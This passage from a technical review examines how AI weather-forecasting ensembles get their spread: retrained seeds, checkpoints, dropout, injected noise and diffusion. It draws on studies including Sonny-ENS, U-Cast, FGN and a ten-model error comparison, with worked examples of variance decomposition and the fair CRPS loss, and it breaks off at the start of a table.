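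A large ensemble should also estimate the probability of an extreme more precisely. For one forecast near Shreveport, Louisiana, the 58 members gave a 17% chance of extreme heat, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.6–28%. The 7,424 members gave 18%, with an interval of 17.1–18.9%. Mahesh and colleagues calculated these intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from the members.

The narrower interval treats the members as independent, although each network supplies 256 of them. Suppose that 5% of the variation in whether a member forecasts extreme heat comes from differences between networks. By the standard formula for grouped samples, 7,424 members in groups of 256 are then worth

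7,424 / (1 + 255 × 0.05) ≈ 540

independent members, and the interval widens to roughly 15–21%. More starting states would barely narrow it further. The 5% is hypothetical, but it shows why even a small difference between seeds matters when each network supplies many members.

Much of the analysis concerns forecasts ten days ahead, when the spread–skill ratio is close to 1. In the public review of *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024), the preprint of the study's first part, the referee Peter Düben warned that a good ratio at that range can mislead. Once members have lost all connection with the actual weather, both they and the outcome are like random days from the same season. The members then differ from their mean by about as much as the outcome does, so the ratio is near 1 even though the forecast has no skill. Düben asked for results at day 2 or 5 instead. The published study notes that the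 ensemble mean still had a lower RMSE than climatology at day 10, so the forecasts retained some skill, but a ratio near 1 is still weaker evidence at day 10 than at day 3.

### Ninety versions from no more than three training runs

Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues combined 90 versions of an adaptive Fourier neural operator with six bred vectors to make a 540-member ensemble in *Towards calibrated ensembles of neural weather model forecasts* (2024; journal version 2025). This network was the predecessor of the one Mahesh and colleagues used.

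The 90 versions are checkpoints saved during training, so most of them don't differ by seed. CW3E, the research centre that led the work, says in its notice *Toward Calibrated Ensembles of Neural Weather Model Forecasts* (2025) that the checkpoints come from different epochs and that the network needs to be trained only once. Mahesh and colleagues instead report that they come from three training runs. Neither account mentions varied training settings. Even if there were three runs with different seeds, the 90 versions would represent only three seeds, compared with 29 in the ensemble of Mahesh and colleagues.

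Checkpoints from one run differed from each other much less than models trained from new seeds did in Fort and colleagues' image classifiers, but only slightly less in Weyn and colleagues' weather model. A good result with 90 checkpoints would show that saving them gives useful variety with little extra compute, but not that new seeds would have given as much variety or more.

The breeding also differs from that of Mahesh and colleagues. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024), which applies the ensemble to a storm over California in 2017, describes six breeding cycles that start from random noise added to ERA5. After every six-hour forecast, the researchers scale the difference between the perturbed and unperturbed forecasts back to the size of the original noise and add it to the next ERA5 state. In the main study, the cycles began on 1 January 2018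 and the test forecasts on 10 January, so the patterns had at least nine days to develop. Mahesh and colleagues used only three steps. They also gave each network its own perturbed states, whereas all 90 versions in this ensemble start from the same six.

Baño-Medina and colleagues report that their ensemble improved on a benchmark ensemble of neural forecasts and was competitive with ECMWF's 51-member ensemble in both error and calibration. Over land, its probabilistic forecasts of surface wind and air temperature were better than ECMWF's. CW3E adds that the ensemble's errors were significantly lower than those of benchmark AI systems and that it rivalled ECMWF's ensemble for surface temperature, surface wind, water vapour and 500-hectopascal height. The neural ensemble took five minutes to produce on one graphics processor.

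The test used 50 start dates from a single winter, much less than the full year that Mahesh and colleagues covered. The results are for all 540 members together, so the advantage over the neural benchmark could come from the 90 checkpoints, the bred vectors or the number of members.

### Dividing the spread between models and starting states

To find out how much each source contributes, one can run every model version from every starting state, which is called a crossed design. Suppose that two networks, A and B, forecast the temperature from two slightly different starting states:

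| | Start 1 | Start 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| Network B | 12 | 24 | 18 |
| Average | 11 | 19 | 15 |

The four forecasts have a variance of 29 around their mean of 15. The averages for the two starting states, 11 and 19, have a variance of 16, which is the part due to the starting state. The averages for the two networks, 12 and 18, have a variance of 9, which is the part due to the network. The remaining 4 is due to the interaction between starting state and network, because changing the starting state moves network B's forecast by 12 degrees but network A's by only 4.

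The example also shows that when only one factor is varied, the result depends on what is held fixed. Changing only the network gives a variance of 1 from start 1 but 25 from start 2, and changing only the starting state gives 4 with network A but 36 with network B. If a forecaster runs only network A from start 1 and network B from start 2, the forecasts differ by 14 degrees, and the forecaster can't tell how much of that difference comes from the network and how much from the starting state. Mahesh and colleagues averaged their experiment over 52 dates, which makes it less sensitive to the choice of starting state, but their perturbations-only ensemble still depends on one network.

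Kühbacher and colleagues used a crossed design in their experiment with the small chaotic system Lorenz '96. Its eight slow variables sit in a ring, and each is linked to 32 fast ones. Slow variable number k changes at the rate

dXₖ/dt = −Xₖ₋₁(Xₖ₋₂ − Xₖ₊₁) − Xₖ + F − (effect of the fast variables)

The product passes influence between neighbours, the second term damps the variable, and F is a constant push, set to 20. The forecast models have to estimate the last term. One unit of time corresponds to about five days of weather. The researchers perturbed the starting states with noise equal to 5% of the system's natural standard deviation.

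Each model was run in 20 versions from every perturbed state. In most of the models, the versions differ only in the random numbers drawn during the forecast, so "seed" means something different here from the seed of a training run. None of the versions is a retrained network. Some of the models contain a neural network that turns random numbers into plausible effects of the fast variables, but all versions of such a model share the same trained weights.

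| Forecast model | What differs between versions | Main source of early spread |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cubic curve | Nothing | Starting states |
| Cubic curve with uncertain coefficients | The four coefficients | Starting states |
| Most neural models with new noise at each step | Noise during the forecast | Starting states |
| Most neural models with persistent noise | Noise during the forecast | Starting states and noise, at comparable levels |
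| Cubic curve with persistent noise | Noise during the forecast | Noise |

One neural model trained with persistent noise behaved like the cubic curve with persistent noise. Persistent noise pushes two forecasts steadily apart because it points the same way for several steps, while new noise at each step partly cancels out.

In all the models with random noise, the interaction between the noise and the starting state became the largest part after about one to two time units, or five to ten days of weather. By then, the effect of each depended strongly on the other, so neither source accounts for a fixed percentage, even within one model.

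Of these models, the cubic curve with uncertain coefficients is the most like a seed ensemble, because each version keeps its own slightly different equations throughout the forecast. The differences between these versions contributed noticeably to the spread only after about three time units, or 15 days. Even tiny differences between models can therefore account for a large share of the spread at long lead times. For retrained networks, their share in the first few days would be a better measure of how much the seeds matter.

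Kühbacher and colleagues treat the system's natural variability as an upper limit on the ensemble's spread, not as a component of it. Adding noise to the models made the spread reach that limit sooner but did not raise the limit.

### Why good calibration does not identify the source

The researchers also ran each perturbed starting state only once, as in an ordinary ensemble. This mixed the sources of spread together, but the mean, spread, errors and calibration were almost the same as in the crossed design. Two ensembles can therefore be equally well calibrated even if nearly all the spread comes from the starting states in one and from the models in the other.

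Tuning makes this more likely in practice. Mahesh and colleagues chose the size of their bred vectors using the spread and error of forecasts for 2018. If their 29 networks had been more alike, larger perturbations could have made up some of the missing spread. Scher and Messori had already found that larger perturbations easily increase spread but also raise RMSE and CRPS.

Comparing one network with 29 tells us more about the effect of seeds than any score for the full ensemble. The comparison suggests that retraining adds spread at lead times of three to five days that bred vectors of the chosen size do not. The 540-member ensemble provides much less evidence about seeds because its versions come from so few training runs.

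The huge ensemble could answer this more exactly without any new training. For each forecast, the 256 members from each network could be averaged. The variance of the 29 averages, after removing any constant difference between the networks, divided by the total variance would give the share due to the networks at each lead time. The remaining share would combine the effect of the starting states with their interaction with the networks, because each network has its own perturbations. The 540-member ensemble could separate all three parts, since its versions share their starting states, but its model share would mainly measure differences between checkpoints.

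Neither ensemble includes a second architecture. Mahesh and colleagues expect that combining forecasting systems with uncorrelated errors could improve skill, and they name ECMWF's model, NeuralGCM, GenCast and their own as systems that differ in basic design. They cannot test this with their 29 networks, which all have the same design and were trained to reduce the same loss.

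## Retraining weather models that already produce random forecasts

Each network that Mahesh and colleagues trained always gives the same forecast from the same starting state, so an ensemble needs separately trained networks or perturbed starting states to have any spread. Newer weather models draw random numbers as they run, so one network can produce any number of different forecasts. Training more networks is worthwhile only if they add something that more forecasts from one network can't.

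### How one network produces many forecasts

The simplest method is to leave dropout on during the forecast. Dropout switches off a random selection of units, called a mask, and each new mask gives a slightly different result. Sonny-ENS and U-Cast, two weather models from 2026, do this with a dropout rate of 10%.

Other models take random numbers as an extra input. FGN, for example, takes 32 random numbers, which influence all of the roughly 87 million values it outputs at each step. In *Data-driven ensemble forecasting with the AIFS*, Alexe, Lang and colleagues describe a version of ECMWF's AI model that receives random noise in its central transformer.

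They also built a diffusion version of the same model. A diffusion model starts from a map of noise and removes the noise a little at a time, guided by the recent weather, until a forecast remains. Different starting noise leads to a different forecast. The ECMWF version needs 20 denoising steps for every 12 hours of weather, whereas a model with dropout or injected noise needs only one pass, as Greenbury and colleagues point out. FGN therefore produces a 15-day forecast eight times as fast as the diffusion model GenCast, according to Alet and colleagues, even though FGN is a larger network and takes twice as many time steps.

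### How the training loss sets the spread

Random numbers do not guarantee a useful spread. A network trained on squared error learns to suppress their effect, because any departure from the average outcome raises its loss. Early dropout ensembles usually had too little spread, which *U-Cast* (Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu, 2026) attributes to training losses of this kind rather than to dropout itself.

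Sonny-ENS and U-Cast instead train on the fair CRPS, as FGN does, using two random forecasts from the same network at a time. For forecasts x₁ and x₂ and an outcome y, the loss is

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

The loss is zero if the outcome lies between the two forecasts, because their distances from it then add up to |x₁ − x₂|. Otherwise, the loss is the distance from the outcome to the nearer forecast. For example, forecasts of 18 and 25 degrees give a loss of 0 when the outcome is 22 and a loss of 5 when it is 30.

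This does not favour making the forecasts as far apart as possible, because the network draws both at random from the same distribution. If that distribution is too wide, both forecasts will often be far off on the same side. The table uses the earlier example of a front, where the noon temperature is equally likely to be 10 or 20 degrees.

| What the network forecasts | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Always 15 | 5 |
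| 13 or 17, with equal probability | 4 |
| 10 or 20, with equal probability | 2.5 |
| 5 or 25, with equal probability | 5 |

In the last row, half of the pairs have one 5 and one 25, and their loss is zero. A quarter of the pairs are both 5 and another quarter are both 25. When the outcome is 20, their losses are 15 and 5, respectively. The network that draws from the true distribution has the lowest average loss in the table.

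The two forecasts must be independent for this to work. If two networks trained together and supplied one forecast each, they could get a loss of zero by having one always forecast far too low and the other far too high. This would be an extreme form of the learner collusion that Jeffares and colleagues found in joint training. Sonny-ENS, U-Cast and FGN avoid it by calculating the loss separately for each network's forecasts. Their training therefore controls the spread of each network's forecasts but does not reward separate networks for differing.

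Generating two forecasts per training step appears to be enough. When Rühling Cachay and colleagues used four, the CRPS improved only marginally and each step needed twice as much compute.

### Three copies of one network

Sonny-ENS, which Cheon (2026) introduced in *Sonny-ENS*, combines three transformers with 68.9 million weights each. They forecast 82 variables on a 1.5° grid in 12-hour steps. Training has three stages:

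1. One network trains for 30 epochs on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018, to reduce the RMSE of single forecasts.
2. The same network trains for five more epochs on the fair CRPS, with dropout on.
3. Three copies of it each train for one last epoch on rollouts that lengthen from one day to three.

Each copy then makes 17 forecasts with different dropout masks, for 51 members in total. All of them start from the same unperturbed ERA5 state.

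The copies are not fully independent seeds because they share all but the last four of their roughly 57 GPU-hours of training. All three start that final stage with identical weights, so the seed cannot change the starting weights, which contributed more disagreement than the order of the data in Fort and colleagues' experiments. Besides the seed, the copies differ in learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Two use the same rate, and the third uses a rate about a third as large.

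In forecasts for 2022, Sonny-ENS had a lower CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 96% of 570 combinations of variable and lead time. Its CRPS was 8.3% lower on average over days 1 to 10, and FGN's was another 6.3% lower. The comparison favours Sonny-ENS at short lead times because it starts from ERA5, which Cheon also uses as the truth, while the other two start from ECMWF's operational analysis. When Cheon started a smaller version of Sonny-ENS from that analysis, its CRPS rose by 9–14% on day 1 but by less than 1.5% on day 10. The physics-based ensemble did better in some cases, such as the record heat in England on 19 July 2022. Its CRPS over the five days before that event was 0.33, compared with 0.50 for Sonny-ENS and 0.52 for FGN.

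To find out where the skill comes from, Cheon changed one part of the system at a time and tested each version on forecasts for 2019.

| Change to Sonny-ENS | Increase in CRPS |
|---|---|
| Network with 20.8 million weights | 5.2% |
| No rollout training | 2.8% |
| One network instead of three | 0.8% |
| Less weight on near-ground wind in rollout training | 0.6% |
| Constant sea temperature instead of a constant departure from normal | 0.2% |

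Network size had more than six times the effect of the number of copies. The full ensembles follow the same pattern, with three copies of the smaller network beating ECMWF's ensemble by 2.8% in 2022, about a third of the larger version's margin.

The 0.8% comes from having more networks, since the fair CRPS does not penalise an ensemble for having few members. Taking exactly 17 forecasts from each network departs only slightly from independent draws. About 32% of all pairs share a network, compared with 33% if each forecast came from a randomly chosen one. Training the two additional copies took about eight of the whole system's 65 GPU-hours. The 0.8% is a poor estimate of what three separate seeds would add. It could be too low because the copies share so much training, and part of the gain may come from the different learning rate.

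Rollout training corrected an error that extra copies probably could not have removed. After CRPS training alone, the smaller version's forecasts drifted in the tropics, and their RMSE for 500-hectopascal height there was 146% higher on day 15 than with rollout training. The network develops this drift before the copies separate, so every copy would start with it.

The spread–skill ratio of Sonny-ENS averaged 0.99 over seven variables and days 1 to 10, in both 2020 and 2022. This is almost ideal, but it describes all 51 members together, and CRPS training could have produced most of that spread within each network. The ratio would probably be lower in daily use, because forecasts would start from an imperfect analysis, which would add error without adding spread.

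### Where the spread enters and where it grows

Cheon also traced the spread inside one of the three networks, running it with eight different series of dropout masks from each of 121 starting times in 2019. To measure the masks' effect at the first step, Cheon used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the first one's internal values into a longer list of features (2,048 here). Only 32 of these features can be active at once at any location.

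The masks changed these features mostly in the tropics, where the variance between forecasts was 3.8 times that beyond 45° latitude. But between 12 hours and three days, the spread in 500-hectopascal height increased by a factor of 4.2 near 50° north, 2.6 near 30° north and only 1.5 at the equator.

The fastest growth was in the mid-latitude storm tracks, where weather systems draw energy from the temperature contrast between the tropics and the poles. Meteorologists estimate how fast small disturbances can grow there with the Eady growth rate:

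0.31 × f × (change in wind with height) / N

Here f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation, and N measures how strongly the air resists vertical movement. A map of this rate correlated at 0.91 with the map of spread growth. The training loss did not specify this pattern, so the network must have learned it from the weather data.

Both maps vary mainly with latitude, so the correlation between them is less impressive than it looks. Cheon also tried to predict when the day-3 spread at a given place would be larger or smaller than usual. The spread at 12 hours explained 1.2% of this variation for 500-hectopascal height. Adding the Eady growth rate raised the figure to 1.6%, and adding 100 of the network's features raised it to 4.6%. The growth rate therefore shows where spread usually grows but adds little to predictions of when it will be unusually large or small. The measurements in the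 tropics also need careful interpretation, because a large change in the network's features need not mean a large change in temperature or wind.

This analysis covers only dropout within one network. Differences between the three copies probably grow in the same regions, so a map of the spread on day 3 could not show how much of it came from dropout and how much from retraining.

### Four networks in U-Cast and in FGN

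U-Cast and FGN each use four networks, but they differ in how much training those networks share.

| | Sonny-ENS | U-Cast | FGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Source of randomness | Dropout | Dropout | 32 random numbers |
| Share of each network's training done in common | 93% | 85% | None |
| What differs between networks | Seed and learning rate | Seed | Seed, including the starting weights |
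| Test with one network | Yes | Yes | Only in a smaller version |

U-Cast uses the U-Net, a convolutional design that shrinks a map in stages and then enlarges it again. Each of its networks has 895 million weights, 13 times as many as those in Sonny-ENS. One U-Net trains for 100 epochs on mean absolute error, which equals the CRPS for a single forecast. Four copies of it then train separately on the fair CRPS for eight epochs each.

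Rühling Cachay and colleagues compared one of these networks with all four on 732 forecasts from 2020. The table shows the CRPS with one network and then with four. Geopotential is height multiplied by the strength of gravity.

| Variable | 1 day | 3 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500-hectopascal geopotential | 20.3 → 19.6 | 55.2 → 53.5 | 256 → 253 |
| East–west wind near the ground | 0.349 → 0.345 | 0.61 → 0.60 | 1.55 → 1.54 |

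Four networks did better than one across nearly all variables and lead times, by up to 4%. For geopotential, the improvement was 3.4% on day 1 and 1.2% on day 10. Forecasts from one network had too little spread, especially in the first week, but with all four together the spread–skill ratio rarely fell below 0.85.

The U-Cast result is better evidence about seeds than the Sonny-ENS test, because the U-Cast copies have the same learning rate. Rühling Cachay and colleagues suggest that forecasts from one network are too alike because all the dropout masks act on the same weights. More masks can't fix this, but separately trained weights can reduce it. U-Cast may also gain more than Sonny-ENS because its copies separate before CRPS training rather than after it. The gains are not directly comparable, however, since U-Cast's 4% is for the most improved variables and Sonny-ENS's 0.8% is an average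 over six.

The source of randomness also affects how much is left for retraining to correct. Rühling Cachay and colleagues replaced dropout with injected noise like FGN's and repeated only the CRPS stage. The spread generally improved, but the CRPS for days 1 to 7 became significantly worse. Injected noise was at a disadvantage in this test because it needs new layers, which were trained only during this short stage, whereas dropout had been on from the beginning.

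FGN comes closest to a true seed ensemble because each network goes through all of training separately. Each network took 490 chip-days to train, while all of U-Cast took 11.8 GPU-days on a much coarser grid. Alet and colleagues did not compare one full-size FGN network with four, but they did test a smaller version with a single network that was about GenCast's size and used the same 12-hour steps.

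| Version of FGN | Average improvement on GenCast's CRPS |
|---|---|
| One smaller network, no rollout training | 2.7% |
| One smaller network, with rollout training | 4.0% |
| Full version with four larger networks | 6.5% |

The full version also uses six-hour steps, so the last 2.5 percentage points combine the effects of larger networks, shorter steps and more seeds. A single network already had most of FGN's advantage over GenCast. Rollout training helped, as it did in Sonny-ENS, and also made the forecasts more stable. Alet and colleagues found that roughly 0.1% of the smaller network's 15-day forecasts became physically unrealistic without rollout training, and found none that did with it.

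### Ensembles of diffusion models

A direct test of retraining diffusion models comes from image generation. In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (January 2026) trained five diffusion models on CIFAR-10 and four on photographs of faces, changing only the seed. They tried several ways of combining the networks, such as averaging their predictions at every denoising step, or picking one network at random to generate each image from start to finish.

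They evaluated the results with the score-matching loss, FID and KID, for all of which lower is better. The score-matching loss is the squared error that the networks are trained to reduce, and it measures how well they estimate the direction from a noisy image towards a clean one. FID and KID compare generated images with real ones, using features from an image classifier.

| Source of the images | CIFAR-10 loss | CIFAR-10 FID | Faces FID | Faces KID |
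|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, average | 0.0284 | 4.79 | 24.20 | 0.015 |
| Best single network | 0.0282 | 4.65 | 21.7 | 0.012 |
| Predictions averaged at every step | 0.0280 | 4.98 | 23.44 | 0.013 |
| One network picked for each image | – | 4.93 | 20.36 | 0.011 |

Averaging the predictions lowered the loss, and the likelihood that the model gives to real images improved slightly as the ensemble grew, but the FID and KID mostly did not improve. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble had a worse FID than the weakest of its five networks. On faces, it did slightly better than its networks did on average, but worse than the best one.

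By the squared-error identity, averaging the five networks' predictions lowers the loss by an amount equal to their predictive diversity. The loss fell from 0.0284 to 0.0280, so this diversity was only about 1.4% of the networks' average loss. FID does not follow this identity. Razafindralambo and colleagues found that small random changes to the predictions, about as large as those made by averaging, affected the FID unpredictably. They also suspect that averaging at every step blurs the images.

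Weather ensembles avoid such blurring by using one network for the whole of each forecast, so picking one network for each image is closer to what they do. This method gave the best result on faces, beating even the best single network, but it did not give the best result on CIFAR-10. The face result is based on four networks of very uneven quality, whose FIDs had a standard deviation of 5.7.

Leaving dropout on in a single network worsened the FID on CIFAR-10 from 4.83 to at least 5.75. The network was trained on squared error, which does not reward a useful spread, so the result fits Rühling Cachay and colleagues' explanation of why early dropout ensembles failed.

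Razafindralambo and colleagues then tried to make the networks more diverse. In one experiment, they trained each of five networks without two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The average FID of a single network rose to 9.65. Averaging the networks' predictions gave an FID of 7.13, and picking one network per image gave 5.86, but an ordinary network trained on all the classes still did better, at 4.79. As with large image classifiers, the extra diversity did not make up for weaker members. Ensembles also helped networks that had trained only briefly, but the benefit disappeared as training continued.

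### Why retrained diffusion models resemble each other

The low diversity fits earlier evidence that diffusion models trained with different seeds learn nearly the same function. A diffusion model turns each pattern of starting noise into a particular image, and *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) reports that models trained separately on CIFAR-10 turn the same noise into almost indistinguishable images.

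Diffusion models with different architectures can still turn the same noise into similar images. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) found this in seven models trained on CIFAR-10, including U-Nets and transformers with different training methods. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) also varied the training images, using two sets of 30,000 faces with no images in common to train U-Nets and transformers. From the same noise, the models produced faces that were more similar to each other than to the nearest training images, so they had not simply memorised their data.

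Wang and colleagues trace much of this agreement to simple statistics. A formula that uses only the average image and the covariances between pixels roughly predicts what the networks generate, and two large random samples of faces have almost the same averages and covariances. When they split the data so that these statistics differed, the models agreed much less.

If weather models behave in the same way, a second diffusion network would produce forecasts much like further forecasts from the first, and a new architecture might add little more. But separately trained networks agree less in fine detail. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) compares two U-Nets trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces and finds that they diverge when only a little noise remains to be removed. Unlike an image generator, a weather model feeds its output into the next step, where small differences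 can grow.

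## How far ten different AI weather models share their errors

In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) compared ten published AI weather models to find out whether models of different designs make the same mistakes. They started each model from the same ERA5 weather states on 30 dates between 2021 and 2024, covering all four seasons, and checked forecasts of up to 15 days against ERA5.

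| Design | One fixed forecast, trained on squared or absolute error | Random forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | AIFS, GraphCast | AIFS-ENS (trained on CRPS) |
| Fourier network on a sphere | SFNO | FourCastNet 3 (trained on CRPS) |
| Transformer | Aurora, FengWu, FuXi, Pangu-Weather | Atlas (diffusion model) |

All ten models were trained mainly on ERA5 and use a grid of about 0.25°. They have between 37 million and 4.3 billion weights and differ in training scheme and years of training data, and some also used additional datasets. Aurora's fine-tuning data run through 2021 and so include some of the test dates. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of a model's architecture from that of its training.

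### The Error Consensus Ratio

To measure how much error the models share, Garg and colleagues average the ten errors at each grid point. This average is the shared error, and whatever remains of a model's error is its own. They square both parts, average them over the globe, and average the models' own parts over the ten models. The Error Consensus Ratio is then

shared part / (shared part + average own part)

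Suppose three models are 1, 3 and 5 degrees too warm at some point. Their shared error is the average, 3, and its square is 9. Subtracting the shared error leaves the models' own errors of −2, 0 and 2, whose squares average 2.67. The ratio is 9/(9 + 2.67), or 0.77.

The shared error is the error of the ten-model mean. By the squared-error identity, the two parts add up to the models' average MSE, so the ratio equals the MSE of the ten-model mean divided by that average.

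Ten equally accurate models with unrelated errors would score 0.1, because averaging them would divide the MSE by ten. A perfectly calibrated ensemble of ten random draws would score 0.55, because its members' errors have a correlation of 0.5. The table gives the results for the height of the 500-hectopascal surface. The last two columns are calculated from the ratio. The "typical model" is the square root of the average MSE.

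| Lead time | Error Consensus Ratio | Average error correlation | RMSE of the mean compared with a typical model | Corrected spread–skill ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 29% lower | 1.11 |
| Day 5 | 0.60 | – | 23% lower | 0.90 |
| Day 8 | 0.62 | 0.60 (day 7) | 21% lower | 0.87 |
| Day 15 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 23% lower | 0.92 |

Averaging the ten models reduces error only as much as averaging two independent models would on day 1, and about 1.6 on day 8. Adding any number of similar models would lower the day-8 ratio only from 0.62 to about 0.58. Still, the ratios are all fairly close to 0.55, so the models differ from one another by roughly as much as the members of a calibrated ensemble should.

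On day 1, the ratio is lower than the 0.56 expected for ten equally accurate models with an error correlation of 0.51. This is probably because the models are not equally accurate, which matters most at short lead times.

The gain also looks smaller when compared with the best model. On day 5, the models' RMSEs ranged from about 24 to 39 metres and averaged about 30. The ten-model mean should therefore have an RMSE of 23 or 24 metres, about the same as the best single model.

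### Whether the shared error comes from the weather

Garg and colleagues interpret a ratio near 1 to mean that the weather's limited predictability causes the errors, and a ratio near 0 to mean that the architectures do. They conclude that most of the error comes from limits that no architecture could overcome. This is a reasonable guess, because these very different networks tended to make their largest errors in the same places. But the ratio also depends on other things, including how the models were trained.

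If all ten models were perfect, only the unpredictability of the weather would cause errors. The seven models that give one fixed forecast would all predict the average outcome (if trained on squared error), so they would make identical errors, each with the smallest achievable MSE, v. The three random models would each draw one possible outcome, for an MSE of 2v. The ten-model mean would have an MSE of 1.03v, compared with an average of 1.3v for the individual models, for a ratio of 0.79. The ratio would be 1 for ten perfect models that all predicted the average and 0.55 for ten perfect random models. It can therefore vary widely with the training losses, even when the weather is equally unpredictable.

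On day 5, the worst model's RMSE was about 60% higher than the best model's, although Garg and colleagues describe the RMSEs as tightly clustered and infer that architecture matters little. Some of this range may come from using only one random forecast from each of the three random models, since even a perfect random model would have an RMSE 41% higher than a perfect forecast of the average.

The ten models also share errors because they all start from ERA5, which is an estimate of the real atmosphere and contains errors of its own. As these errors grow, they push every forecast in a similar direction. Better observations would reduce this part of the error, and starting the models from different analyses would make it less similar across models.

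The models also share most of their training data. A constant bias in ERA5 would not count as an error here, because the test also treats ERA5 as the truth. But if 40 years of data contain too few examples of some kind of weather, all ten models will have seen too few. In five-day forecasts of two severe American cold spells, every model underestimated the extremes. The shortfall grew by 0.34 to 0.56 standard deviations for each extra standard deviation of cold. Garg and colleagues attribute this to the loss function and to gaps in the training data. However, even a good forecast will look too mild on average over only the cases that turned out extreme.

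The predictability explanation fits near-ground temperature less well. Its ratio was about 0.63 at six hours, fell to 0.56 by day 1, and stayed above 0.53 through day 15. If chaos caused most of the shared error, the ratio should be low at six hours, when small errors have had little time to grow. Information missing from every model's inputs, or noise in ERA5, might better explain the high value.

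Two models, FuXi and FengWu, also became unstable in long rollouts. Their total kinetic energy, as measured by Garg and colleagues, changed by a factor of about two over the forecast, while most of the others stayed much closer to the correct level. Both still ranked among the three most accurate models for 500-hectopascal height at most lead times, because large-scale patterns dominate that score. Their drift may have contributed to the fall in the ratio after day 8, and repeating the calculation without them would show how much.

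Garg and colleagues also show theoretically that, as the grid becomes finer, the error due to limited capacity shrinks at the same rate for Fourier networks, graph networks and transformers. This does not establish that their errors are equally small on a 0.25° grid, because errors that shrink at the same rate can still differ by a large constant factor.

A physics-based model would help separate these explanations, because it does not learn its equations from ERA5. If it made the same errors from the same starting states, the AI models' training could not be the main cause. Garg and colleagues left such models out to focus on differences between AI systems.

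### A failure that different designs share

Selz and Craig (2026) did include a physics-based model in their experiment, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, which tested how forecasts respond to tiny changes in the starting state. They use "butterfly effect" to mean more than ordinary chaos. In the real atmosphere, smaller disturbances should grow faster, so even almost perfect observations could not extend forecasts beyond a certain range.

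One study ran six AI models and ICON, a physics-based model, from five initial states for 26 June 2021 that differed by a thousandth of the normal uncertainty in ECMWF's analysis. In the highest-resolution version of ICON, the variance of the wind between forecasts grew by about five orders of magnitude in 12 hours. The study then checked six features of how the differences between forecasts grew.

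| Feature | ICON | AI runs without numerical noise | AI runs with numerical noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the first 12 hours | Very fast | Slow | Faster, by varying amounts |
| Where the differences are largest | In rainy areas | Where an ordinary ensemble has most spread | Spread widely as noise |
| Correlation with the pattern of spread in ECMWF's ensemble | About 0.2 | Above 0.5 | Varies |
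| Size of the dominant differences | Shifts to small scales | Shifts to large scales | Shifts somewhat to small scales |
| Growth due to air flowing together or apart | More than half | 30–40% | Less than half |
| Limit on forecast range | 12–13 days | None | 15–17 days in the clearest cases |

Pangu-Weather and Aurora had no numerical noise, while GraphCast and GenCast did. FourCastNet 2 and NeuralGCM had it on GPUs but not on CPUs. The noise probably comes from the lower precision of GPU calculations, which introduces rounding errors larger than the tiny changes being tested.

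Much of the variety among the AI models therefore came from computer arithmetic. The noise-free runs used two transformers, a Fourier network and a hybrid that solves physics equations for the large-scale flow, yet all four models responded similarly and produced very similar patterns of spread.

Selz and Craig think the training data are the likely cause. All six models learned from analyses of past weather, and these analyses contain errors about a thousand times larger than the changes being tested. Most of the models also have similar losses.

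Hassanzadeh and colleagues varied the data used to train 12 networks on the Lorenz '96 system. All had the same architecture and squared-error loss, but some were trained to predict forwards in time and others backwards. Networks that saw only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, showed no butterfly effect. Networks that saw both slow and fast variables at every step of the simulation showed something close to it, but their forecasts of the slow variables had about seven times the error. Because the data contained no analysis errors, Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing butterfly effect to a lack of detail in the data, since averaging out small, fast processes also removes the errors that grow from them.

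Under either explanation, AI models with different designs make similar errors because they learn from similar data. They can therefore share a behaviour that the physics-based model lacks, and their agreement is weak evidence about the atmosphere.

The experiment does not show that the missing butterfly effect causes the errors the ten models share. After about two days, differences grew at a similar rate in all the AI models and in ICON. Selz and Craig see no sign that the missing effect harms ordinary forecasts, whose starting errors are much larger. They also used only one starting date, although the weather varied widely across the globe.

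### Errors at different spatial scales

A single ratio for the whole globe gives most weight to large weather systems. Garg and colleagues therefore also compared the models at each wavelength. For two models with error energies E₁ and E₂ at some wavelength, they calculated

|E₁ − E₂| / (E₁ + E₂)

and averaged it over pairs of models. Energies of 3 and 2 give 0.2, and equal energies give 0.

At wavelengths above about 2,000 km, the averages were between 0.10 and 0.20 both within and between architecture families. Below about 800 km, models from different families differed more than models from the same family. Garg and colleagues call this gap an "architecture fingerprint". Graph networks were the most alike, at 0.10–0.15 for wavelengths near 400 km.

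The measure compares how much error two models have, but not where the errors occur. If one model puts a storm too far east and another puts it too far west by the same distance, their errors could have the same energy at every wavelength and still partly cancel in an average. So a low score at large scales does not show that the models share those errors, and a high score at small scales may only mean that one model is blurrier. Correlating the errors separately at each wavelength would show at which wavelengths averaging helps.

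The evidence for the fingerprint is also thin. Only five pairs of models share a family: three among the graph networks, one among the Fourier networks and one among the transformers. AIFS and AIFS-ENS, one of the graph-network pairs, both come from ECMWF and use the same training data. Differences in training loss may also widen the gap, because squared-error training removes fine detail that random forecasts keep. Loss cannot be the whole explanation, since the graph networks include both kinds of model and are still the most alike.

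### Changing one part of a model

Ablation studies, which change or remove one part of a model at a time, test the effect of architecture in a more controlled way. In *Architectural insights into and training methodology optimization of Pangu-Weather*, To, Quinting and colleagues (2024) rebuilt a small version of Pangu-Weather and trained it and four variants on the same data from 2008 to 2018. Pangu-Weather divides the atmosphere into patches and uses a process called attention to learn which nearby patches matter for each forecast. Its developers had introduced three-dimensional attention and a large set of learned numbers tied to latitude and height.

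| Version | Weights (millions) | Lowest validation loss |
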